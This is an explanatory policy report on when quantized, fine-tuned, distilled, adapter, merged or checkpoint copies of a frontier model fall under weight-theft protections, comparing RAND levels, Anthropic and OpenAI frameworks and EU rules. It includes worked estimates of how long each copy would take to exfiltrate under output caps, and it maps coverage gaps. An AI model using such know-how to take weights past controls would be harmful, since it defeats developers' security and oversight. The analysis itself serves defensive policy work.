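# When a distilled, quantized or fine-tuned copy counts as the same protected frontier model

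## What is a derivative, and what do weight controls cover?

The weights of an AI model, also called its parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored as a very large file. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, promise to guard that file against theft. These companies also shrink the model to run on fewer chips, train it further for particular jobs, save copies of it partway through training, and use its outputs to train smaller models. A derivative is any model or file made from the original's weights or outputs. Whether a promise to protect "the weights" covers derivatives depends on how "the weights" is defined.

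### Why a stolen copy matters

Most users have no access to a frontier model's weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can block requests with a filter, find patterns of misuse in its logs, and close accounts. Someone who copies the weights onto their own machines avoids all of these controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's measures for its model Claude Opus 4 and gives this as the reason for guarding weights. The threat it addresses is help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. A private copy allows the long, repeated interaction that, according to the report, such help requires.

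A stolen copy keeps any refusals trained into its weights. These offer little protection, since Anthropic expects that further training can probably remove them easily.

A thief also avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from the American policy research organisation, compares that cost with the cost of running a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, on the estimate RAND used (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and might work out the architecture from the structure of the file.

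RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive described the leaked file as a quantized version of an older model, so that leak involved a derivative.

### What weight controls do

Weight controls are measures that limit who can read, copy or move a model's weights. Access limits are the most familiar kind. RAND proposes five security levels, and at the middle one, at most 100 people could run their own code against the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Anthropic employees who need the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their permission then expires automatically.

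Encryption makes a weight file useless to anyone without the key, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them. The experts RAND interviewed therefore had high hopes for confidential computing, where the weights are decrypted only inside a sealed part of the hardware.

Limits on outbound data are there in case both of these fail. If data can leave the machines that hold the weights only very slowly, even an intruder with full access needs a long time to steal a huge file.

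RAND's report also introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that developers' frameworks now cite. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should withstand and lists measures it thinks the level would require.

| Level | Attackers in view | Some of RAND's measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only, with checks on copies across the network |
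| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage sites; vetted interfaces, an isolated network, or a cap on output (for example 1% of the weights' size a year) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A hardware cap on all continuous connections together (for example 5% a year) |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network with at most 50 GB leaving each month, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |

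The cap looks looser at SL4 (5%) than at SL3 (1%) because the SL4 cap covers all outgoing data, while the SL3 cap covers only one kind of interface for researchers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, drafted by a task force of security specialists, many of them from the AI companies.

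A developer can cite RAND's levels without adopting its measures. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aligns its own levels with RAND's goals and principles but expressly leaves aside the concrete measures. This leaves a gap for derivatives, because one of those measures is RAND's rule that the SL2 requirements apply to every copy on the company network, including copies researchers make for their own use.

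Anthropic's published account of its limits on outbound data is also general. Anthropic calls the limits preliminary and gives no figure for them. They are meant to keep the rate low enough that an attacker who had broken through most other defences would still struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. The limits are among more than 100 controls, and Anthropic singled them out in its announcement as more specific to weights, because they use the model's size to the defender's advantage.

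Only large files have that advantage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up about methods and design know-how, notes that such knowledge can leak in a short conversation and, unlike weights, generally has no single digital artifact to isolate. Weights look easy to guard by comparison as long as they are in one large file, but derivatives create many files, some of them small.

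### How each kind of derivative comes about

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A program splits the weights into blocks of, say, 64 and chooses evenly spaced values across each block's range; 4 bits allow 16 values. It then replaces each weight with the code of the nearest value and saves the codes with a scale factor for the block. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes code 2, and the software that runs the model reads it back as 0.2. The missing 0.034 cannot be recovered from that file. A byte-by-byte comparison with the original would find no match, although the two models compute nearly the same thing.

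Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The program loads the existing weights, runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it saves a new file of the same size in which most weights have changed a little. Developers can use this method to make a helpful-only version for testing, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. They can also make an "unlearned" model by training it to increase the error on hazardous text while keeping the error steady on everything else. This model also has the same size and shape as the original.

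An adapter captures the effect of fine-tuning in a small separate file. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, describe the common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. A model's weights sit mostly in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the method leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapted model then computes with W + BA. Take a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 and a rank of 16:

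- W holds 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million numbers.
- B and A together hold 2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many.

The adapter does nothing without the base model. Anyone who has both can load them together, or add BA to W once and save an ordinary full-size model with no separate adapter visible.

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. The simplest method sets the weights with the smallest magnitude to zero, while others remove whole rows or layers. Some retraining usually follows to recover lost performance. Zeros save space only if the file format skips them. If half of a model's 16-bit weights are removed and the format uses one extra bit per position to mark which ones remain, the file averages 9 bits per original weight instead of 16.

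Merging combines two models of the same architecture, usually fine-tuned versions of the same model, by averaging their corresponding weights. The merged model derives from both, but every one of its weights may differ from the corresponding weight in each.

In distillation, a developer runs many prompts through a large model, the teacher, records the outputs, and trains another model, the student, to produce the same ones. If the student's weights start as random numbers, none of the teacher's weights are copied into it. An in-house team can record the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which gives more information than the chosen words alone. Outsiders can do a version of distillation with only paid access to the teacher's application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends it requests.

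RAND lists distillation as an attack, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to compute the actual weights from the model's answers. Extraction has worked for small parts of commercial models. RAND's experts disagreed about whether it could work for a whole model, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

A checkpoint is a copy of the model as it stood at one point in training, and making one requires no deliberate alteration. Training runs for weeks or months, and the software regularly saves all the weights to disk so that a crash does not destroy the work. It often also saves the data it needs to resume training, which can make a checkpoint several times larger than the finished weights. RAND mentions forgotten checkpoints among the less secure copies that attackers look for.

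### What file size does to a limit on outbound data

Suppose the original model has a trillion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the file takes 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits, it takes 0.5 TB plus a little for the scale factors, so a fixed limit on how fast data can leave delays it a quarter as long. RAND's example limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size a year, or 100 GB a year for the 16-bit file. An attacker who used the whole allowance would need twenty years to take the 16-bit file and five to take the 4-bit one.

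RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit weights when they set a limit, whatever precision they use themselves, because an attacker who copies only 4 bits of each weight can still get a decent model. It also notes that if a model consists of many specialised sub-networks, part of it, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous by itself. To leave a margin, it recommends treating the effective size as a tenth of the size in memory, or less. For the trillion-weight original, a tenth is 0.2 TB, so an annual limit of 5% would be 10 GB.

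Legitimate answers have to fit under the same limit. Rinberg and colleagues found that if a model shortens its answer and a program then compresses the result, the text shrinks to about 3% of its original size. Compression on that scale would make a tight limit more practical.

Thiergart and colleagues state that limiting outbound data works only where protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that developers otherwise need other controls. RAND likewise warns that such limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

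### One original and eight copies

A hypothetical case shows the differences. The original is the trillion-weight model above, and the student has 20 billion weights. Both use 16 bits per weight. The adapter has rank 16. For simplicity, assume that every matrix in the original is 10,000 by 10,000 and gets its own pair of thin matrices, so the adapter contains 3.2 billion numbers in all. The last column assumes the limit of 100 GB a year.

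| Copy | What sets it apart from the original | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | Same weights, another product name, different safeguards around it | 2 TB | 20 years |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Every weight rounded | 0.5 TB | 5 years |
| 3. Helpful-only version | Training without the usual refusals | 2 TB | 20 years |
| 4. Unlearned copy | Further training to forget hazardous knowledge | 2 TB | 20 years |
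| 5. Bare adapter | Only the added numbers, without the base model | 6.4 GB | 23 days |
| 6. In-house student | A new, smaller model that imitates the original | 40 GB | 5 months |
| 7. Outsiders' student | The same idea, carried out elsewhere on API outputs | Outsiders decide | No weights leave |
| 8. Early checkpoint | The weights as they stood early in training | 2 TB | 20 years |

The renamed twin has a real parallel. Anthropic already runs one model with different safeguards for different people, exempting vetted customers from some of its filters. Those filters make no difference to someone who steals the model file.

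A student model trained by outsiders differs from the other derivatives because the developer never holds the file and so cannot secure it. The developer can only control the supply of answers used to train it. RAND recommends, from SL3 upwards, that developers detect and block queries that look like distillation attempts. It also groups distillation with attacks that yield the weights "or a functional equivalent", a phrase that extends the idea of weights beyond any particular set of numbers.

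### Three coverage tests

A coverage test is a rule that decides whether a derivative falls under the original's weight controls. There are three main candidates:

- **Shared parameters:** a derivative is covered if its weights are the original's weights, whether unchanged or altered.
- **Equal capability:** a derivative is covered if it does as well as the original on hazard evaluations, which test for capabilities that could help cause mass harm, such as skill with weapons or cyberattacks.
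- **Recovery cost:** a derivative is covered if someone could bring it back to the original's hazardous capability with little compute, data, skill and money.

A sentence like "only these people can access the weights" has no fixed meaning until the developer picks a definition. Suppose 20 people can read the original's file, another 150 researchers use the 4-bit copy, another 50 testers hold the unlearned copy, and another 30 engineers can open the early checkpoint. Suppose also that the 4-bit copy scores like the original on hazard evaluations, while the unlearned copy and the checkpoint score far lower. Retraining the unlearned copy would cost little, but finishing the checkpoint's training would cost a lot. The number of people with access to the weights is then 250 by shared parameters, 170 by equal capability and 220 by recovery cost. A developer that counts only the original's file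 could truthfully say 20.

The choice also changes which threats a developer commits to defend against. In its 2025 standard, Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and as "basic" if they don't. It places sophisticated insiders outside the standard's scope. If the 4-bit copy counts as model weights, all 150 researchers who use it fall into that excluded group.

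## What do developers' safety frameworks say about derivatives?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which AI capabilities it considers most dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI tie the security of a model's weights to its capabilities, so stronger protection starts when a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. The company first has to decide whether a derivative is a new model that needs its own classification or part of a model that already has one.

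Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no rule for deciding when a derivative counts as the same model. It defines "in-scope" and "highly capable" models, but not "model" itself. The 12-term glossary in version 2.2 (2025) also omits the word. That version did have several provisions that settle particular cases, but most of them are missing from version 3.4.

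### What triggers weight security

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
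| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI requires security controls that meet its High standard. These controls apply during development, so OpenAI cannot postpone them by keeping the model in-house. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits in the 2025 text to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

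None of these thresholds depends on how a model was made. A distilled student or a 4-bit copy crosses High if it can automate attacks on well-defended targets. This resembles the equal-capability test, except that OpenAI compares the model with a fixed threshold and not with an original. If the original is only just above High, a copy that loses a little skill to quantization could fall below it, while a copy of a much stronger model could lose far more and stay above.

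Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Three of its four capability thresholds mention the theft of weights:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections | A strong argument that stolen weights would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
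| Replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | The same argument for every attacker, including those backed by leading states, and for insiders with the highest access |

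The remaining threshold concerns sabotage by AI systems themselves. ASL-3 is the set of protections that Anthropic first activated for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic explains in an appendix that it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. This affects derivatives because a list of controls has to specify which files it covers, while an argument about theft has to cover any file whose loss would make a catastrophe significantly more likely, whatever the company calls it. A developer could hardly make that argument honestly while keeping an unguarded 4-bit copy on an office server. But the developer also writes the argument, and version 3.4 doesn't require an inventory of derivatives to check it against.

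### "Stolen or modified model weights"

For the novel weapons and automated research thresholds, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework recommends protection against harm through "unauthorized access to or modification of models (including via stolen or modified model weights)". This is the closest it comes to mentioning derivatives.

"Modified" might refer to any altered version, including those the developer makes, but "unauthorized" suggests a narrower meaning, in which an attacker does the modifying. On that reading, the phrase does not specify how well Anthropic must guard a helpful-only version that its testers make with permission.

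Even the narrower reading affects derivatives, because the developer must consider what a thief could turn a stolen file into. If a well-resourced team could restore the unlearned copy's hazardous knowledge, stealing that copy would help the team cause harm, and the developer could not make the recommended argument without guarding it. The recommendation therefore leads to something like the recovery-cost test, although Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly.

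How much attackers could spend on recovery would then depend on the threshold. For known weapons, the recommendation applies to individuals and relatively small teams, so a copy that only a large, expert group could restore might need little protection. For automated research, it applies to attackers backed by leading states, who could afford almost any amount of retraining, so the same copy could fall under the controls at that threshold.

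### What the 2025 policy required for a changed model

Version 2.2 set a procedure for deciding when a model needed new tests. Anthropic applied it to both new and existing models. A preliminary check determined whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of these was enough:

- On automated tests in areas relevant to risk, the model's improvement was equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
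- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out its capabilities had accumulated.

Effective compute converts a gain in performance into the extra training that would have produced it. Suppose the last model tested took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A newer version reaches the fourfold threshold if it performs as well as the older one would have after 4 × 10²⁶ operations, even if better methods let the developer train it with far less computing. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question. It measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning.

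A model below both thresholds needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment. A fine-tuned version made two months after the last assessment, with an improvement worth 1.5 times the effective compute, would not have required a full assessment. Neither would a 4-bit copy, since there is no reason to expect it to outperform the original.

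Both marks detect gains in capability, but many derivatives have lost some. Version 2.2 has no separate procedure for deciding whether such a loss justifies weaker protection, but it does put the burden of proof on Anthropic. It defines ASL-3 as the level a model needs when Anthropic cannot certify that the lower level, ASL-2, is appropriate. If tests failed to show that a model was far enough below the danger thresholds, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed them. On the most natural reading, a team that wanted to move an unlearned copy to ASL-2 storage would first have had to show that the copy was far enough below those thresholds.

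The evidence had to account for attackers who might steal the weights or use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic therefore tested versions without safety training and considered what fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. In a footnote, it also called for some headroom, in case a thief or a customer of its fine-tuning service used the model in the following months to create one that did cross a threshold. This is effectively a recovery-cost test with limits on resources (methods available to "a moderately resourced group") and time. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

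In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy history page, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's skills (Anthropic, 2026). In one area, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy then required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. For a derivative near the threshold, though, a weak test could determine whether it gets guarded or ordinary storage.

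### Copies and checkpoints in the 2025 text

Other parts of version 2.2 governed files more directly. Its ASL-2 security standard, the baseline for every Anthropic model, called for strict protocols on weight copies across company networks and allowed storage only on approved, restricted systems. Like the shared-parameters test, a rule about copies applies regardless of how a copy scores. It clearly covers an exact duplicate on a researcher's machine, but it is less certain whether a rounded or fine-tuned version counts as a "copy".

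The policy set conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it, so Anthropic could not comply simply by withholding a dangerous derivative from customers. Under the policy, Anthropic would delete the weights of a model that needed ASL-3 security if it could not protect them even with temporary measures.

Anthropic judged checkpoints by whether they were as capable as the model that required ASL-3 security. It promised not to train any model that capable until the security was ready. It would monitor a model's capabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and pause once they matched that model's. It counted models as "comparable" at an effective-compute ratio of 1 or more, a much stricter threshold than the fourfold one for new tests. An early checkpoint of the trillion-weight original would have been well below this threshold, and one from the last days of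 training would have been at or close to it.

The 2025 policy thus contained elements of all three coverage tests, each for a different purpose, but did not rank them. The baseline rule would restrict where an early checkpoint could be stored because it is a copy of weights, while the training rule would exclude it from the higher level because it is weak.

In notes from October 2024 that it called non-binding, Anthropic described plans to divide internal access by type of asset, with several clearance levels, and to provide research tools that give no direct access to weights. Under such a scheme, someone has to assign each new file a type, and for a derivative that decision may matter more than the wording of the policy. The notes include no rule for classifying a compressed model or an adapter.

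### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has neither the fourfold nor the six-month threshold. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all publicly deployed models. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment (pursuing unintended goals) or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

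This scope leaves out many in-house derivatives. A helpful-only version may answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses, but chemical and biological risk is not a ground for including an internal model in the report. A 4-bit copy used only by researchers adds no new capability, so the report would not cover it separately either. The report would cover the copy's protection only if Anthropic treated the copy as part of the deployed original.

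For each model in scope, Anthropic promises to describe the evidence about that model's capabilities and the measures in place, including security. It says it will probably analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". A footnote to its industry recommendations also allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so that each release does not need a new one.

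Grouping could help with derivatives, because a report that analysed the original and its 4-bit copy together and described the controls on both would show that the copy was covered. But "similar" has no definition. It could mean shared weights, close test scores or the same product family, and each meaning gives a different group. Analysing two models together also doesn't commit Anthropic to guarding them equally, so a small student model might be grouped with its teacher and still be stored under much weaker controls.

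Anthropic also publishes a new analysis outside its regular schedule when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar duty applies within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Like the 2025 marks, these triggers cover only increases in capability or risk, and "significantly" now has no numerical definition.

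A Risk Report could still supply the rule that the policy lacks. Once a report describes a protective measure, Anthropic must keep to it or report noteworthy changes. If the next report stated that every quantized and fine-tuned version of a model has the same access limits as the original, Anthropic could not relax those limits without reporting it. Until then, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means. The officer had this power in 2025 too, but version 2.2 included a promise to clarify unintended ambiguities in the next update, and version 3.4 does not.

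### Copies held by partners, customers and imitators

Some derivatives are made or run outside the developer's own systems. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how "all relevant models" would meet its ASL-3 standards, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This requirement covered theft as well as misuse, so Anthropic could not leave a model out of its security case because a cloud provider was running it. The clause did not specify whether a partner could compress or fine-tune the model, or who would be responsible for the resulting derivative. Version 3.4 has no corresponding clause, but it tasks the Responsible Scaling Officer with reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

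Customers can produce derivatives through a fine-tuning service, which the 2025 policy treated mainly as a matter of safe use. Anthropic would filter the customer's training data for harmful material and run automated checks that the model's safeguards had not degraded. The policy exempted a very small number of low-risk cases involving company personnel. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic warned that unmoderated fine-tuning by untrusted users, or a release of the weights, might make it impossible to pass the required tests of those safeguards.

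In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to defending ASL-2 models against distillation attacks by outsiders, but it removed that commitment in October 2024. It explained that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that ASL-2 models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. That reasoning suggests a commitment at ASL-3. However, the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 covers attempts to steal weights and does not mention distillation, and in version 3.4 the word appears only in the changelog entry recording the removal. RAND, by contrast, recommends detecting distillation attempts from SL3 upwards.

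### How the companies have classified actual models

The companies' published decisions about named models rely on capability. In *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based the decision on evidence that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. That reasoning would also apply to a compressed Astra that could still do this, but it would not justify placing a weaker descendant at the same level just because it came from Astra.

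In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore relied on an earlier promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6.

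Opus 4.5 was the baseline for comparison here. Anthropic does not say in its statement whether it trained Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5's weights, and neither the shared name nor similar scores would prove that it did. The answer does not affect whether this promise requires a report. A model trained from scratch would need one if it clearly surpassed Opus 4.5, while a compressed version of Opus 4.6 that did no better than Opus 4.5 would not.

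Outsiders may be unable to learn a model's lineage. Version 3.4 permits Anthropic to remove technical details of its models and training methods from public Risk Reports. Anthropic must disclose any removal and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report. External reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, see nearly all of it but may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture or size. A public report could therefore group a student model with its teacher without revealing that one was distilled from the other.

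In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August, it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Monitoring is separate from weight security, but overhead that large gives any developer a reason to keep derivatives out of the strictest class where it can.

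OpenAI's later proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would make capability more central still. It suggests that developers agree on shared thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. Such a standard would still have to specify which version of a model to measure, since fine-tuning can change how well a model predicts ordinary text without removing its other skills.

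### The eight copies under Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's texts differ in how they treat the hypothetical trillion-weight original and its eight copies. The table assumes that the original needs ASL-3 protection and that only the renamed twin and the in-house student have been publicly released. Where the wording leaves room for judgement, the table uses the most natural reading.

| Copy | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
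|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | ASL-3, with no new assessment | In the Risk Report, probably grouped with the original |
| 2. 4-bit copy | ASL-3 unless tests support a lower level | Covered if it counts as part of the original |
| 3. Helpful-only version | ASL-3; testers need such a version to measure the original | Covered if it counts as part of the original |
| 4. Unlearned copy | ASL-3 unless tests, with headroom for retraining, support a lower level | No rule; the argument about theft should consider retraining |
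| 5. Bare adapter | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| 6. In-house student | Depends on its own capability, with headroom | In the Risk Report; security level not specified |
| 7. Outsiders' student | Not covered | Not covered |
| 8. Early checkpoint | Baseline storage rules; higher level once capability matches | No rule |

The adapter is hard to classify because both texts base their thresholds on what a model can do. It has no capability to measure on its own. If tested with the original model, it would score at the original's level, but a thief who took only the adapter would have no model to use it with.

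## Where do laws and codes of practice draw the line?

Developers' frameworks can leave "model" undefined, but a law has to specify what it regulates. The European Union's code of practice treats a model as a family of versions. The EU's guidelines depend on who changed the model, and American laws mostly use the amount of computation spent on training. Legislators wrote most of these definitions to decide which companies must assess risks and publish reports, so applying them to a compressed file or a student model takes some interpretation.

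### Many versions of one model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including adequate cybersecurity, on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

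Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security. Their glossary allows one model to have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or with different safeguards. The meaning of "model" then depends on what the company is doing:

- **Assessing or reducing risk:** "model" means all the versions that together create the risk. These include at least the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.
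- **Comparing models:** "model" means a single version.

The renamed twin and the helpful-only version therefore belong with the original when a company assesses risk. The glossary doesn't mention quantization, but a 4-bit copy is most naturally read as another version. An in-house student model is harder to classify. If only a few researchers use it, it isn't on the minimum list, and the company has to judge whether it adds to the risk.

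The security measures apply to "unreleased model parameters" and include a registry of every place where a company stores them. This wording makes it easier to classify an adapter on its own, which was hard to do under Anthropic's policies. The adapter's numbers are some of a fine-tuned model's parameters, so on that reading a company would have to protect the adapter even if it stored the base model elsewhere.

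The code lets companies phase in security as a model's capabilities increase, so an early checkpoint could have lighter protection than the finished model and still count as the same model.

### The exemption for models weaker than public ones

A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free.

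This is one of the places where "model" means a single version, so a company can compare its distilled student with a public model without counting the teacher's capabilities or showing that the whole family is weaker.

Suppose the original scores 80 on a hazard evaluation, the best public model scores 50 and the student scores 45. Suppose $10,000 of further training would raise the student to 75 but the public model only to 60. The student might gain more from the extra training because training on the original's outputs gave it knowledge that it doesn't yet use well.

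| Model | Score now | Score after $10,000 of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Not needed |
| Best public model | 50 | 60 |
| In-house student | 45 | 75 |

The student model is exempt because of its current scores. But a thief who spent $10,000 improving it would get a much better model than by spending the same amount on the public model. The argument for the exemption works only if the two models are about equally easy to improve, and the exemption doesn't require that.

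Other parts of the code could narrow this gap. When companies carry out full risk assessments, the code (Samwald et al.) requires them to test for the capabilities that a model can likely attain, using methods such as fine-tuning. The testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant attackers. If "capabilities" means the same thing in the exemption, the company has to compare 75 with 60, and the student stays protected. This reading fits the code's instruction to interpret its terms according to their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But the exemption doesn't refer to the testing rules, so a company could argue that ordinary scores are enough.

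It is also unclear whether "inferior" refers to all capabilities or only hazardous ones. The unlearned copy might contain less knowledge about weapons than a public model but be far better at everything else. Such a copy isn't exempt if the comparison includes every capability, but it is exempt if only hazardous ones count, even though someone might easily restore the missing knowledge. A student model that is weak in general but unusually good at virology would be exempt under the first comparison and protected under the second.

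The exemption also changes over time. Each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, more private derivatives may fall below it. A company could then stop protecting a student model that has not changed.

### What "similarly safe or safer" means

The code has a separate category for models that are no riskier than one a company has already examined. The comparison starts with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

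- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Another model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher, and no known difference is likely to increase the risk materially. The company can ignore a small improvement that doesn't materially affect risk, but it must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information.

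A weak student model could easily qualify with its teacher as the reference, because it scores lower and might never become as dangerous as the teacher, even if someone improved it. The helpful-only version would qualify less easily, because the company knows it lacks safeguards.

Qualifying reduces the company's testing and reporting work. For example, the company no longer needs independent outside evaluations for that risk. Qualifying doesn't remove the security commitment, whose only exemption is for models weaker than public ones. The company could therefore skip an outside evaluation of the student and still have to protect it.

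The student could also lose its status if it is stored insecurely. The code lists vulnerability to theft and inadequate infrastructure security among the sources of systemic risk. If the company judged the teacher's risks acceptable because it guarded the teacher well, it can't assume that the risks of a student kept on an ordinary server are acceptable too. If the teacher stops being a safe reference, the company has six months to find another one or apply the full code to the student.

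### The same provider and the one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the AI Act. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They name distillation, quantization and merging as techniques that make it hard to draw the boundary between one model and another.

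The Commission defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and anything the same provider then develops from it, before or after release, is the same model. This includes early checkpoints. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, so the provider must still protect a compressed or unlearned copy, even under a new name, although "adequate" allows different levels of protection.

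A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Orrick's analysis, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that the final text applies this threshold only to downstream companies, not to the original provider.

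For a typical large language model, the Commission estimates training computation with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the hypothetical original, with its trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

- Training the original took 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
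- A third of that is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which would pay for further training on about 6.7 trillion tokens.
- Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.005% of the original amount.

A customer could remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a billion tokens and stay far below the threshold. Quantization needs little or no training, so it would almost never reach the threshold either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

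The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, it uses a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

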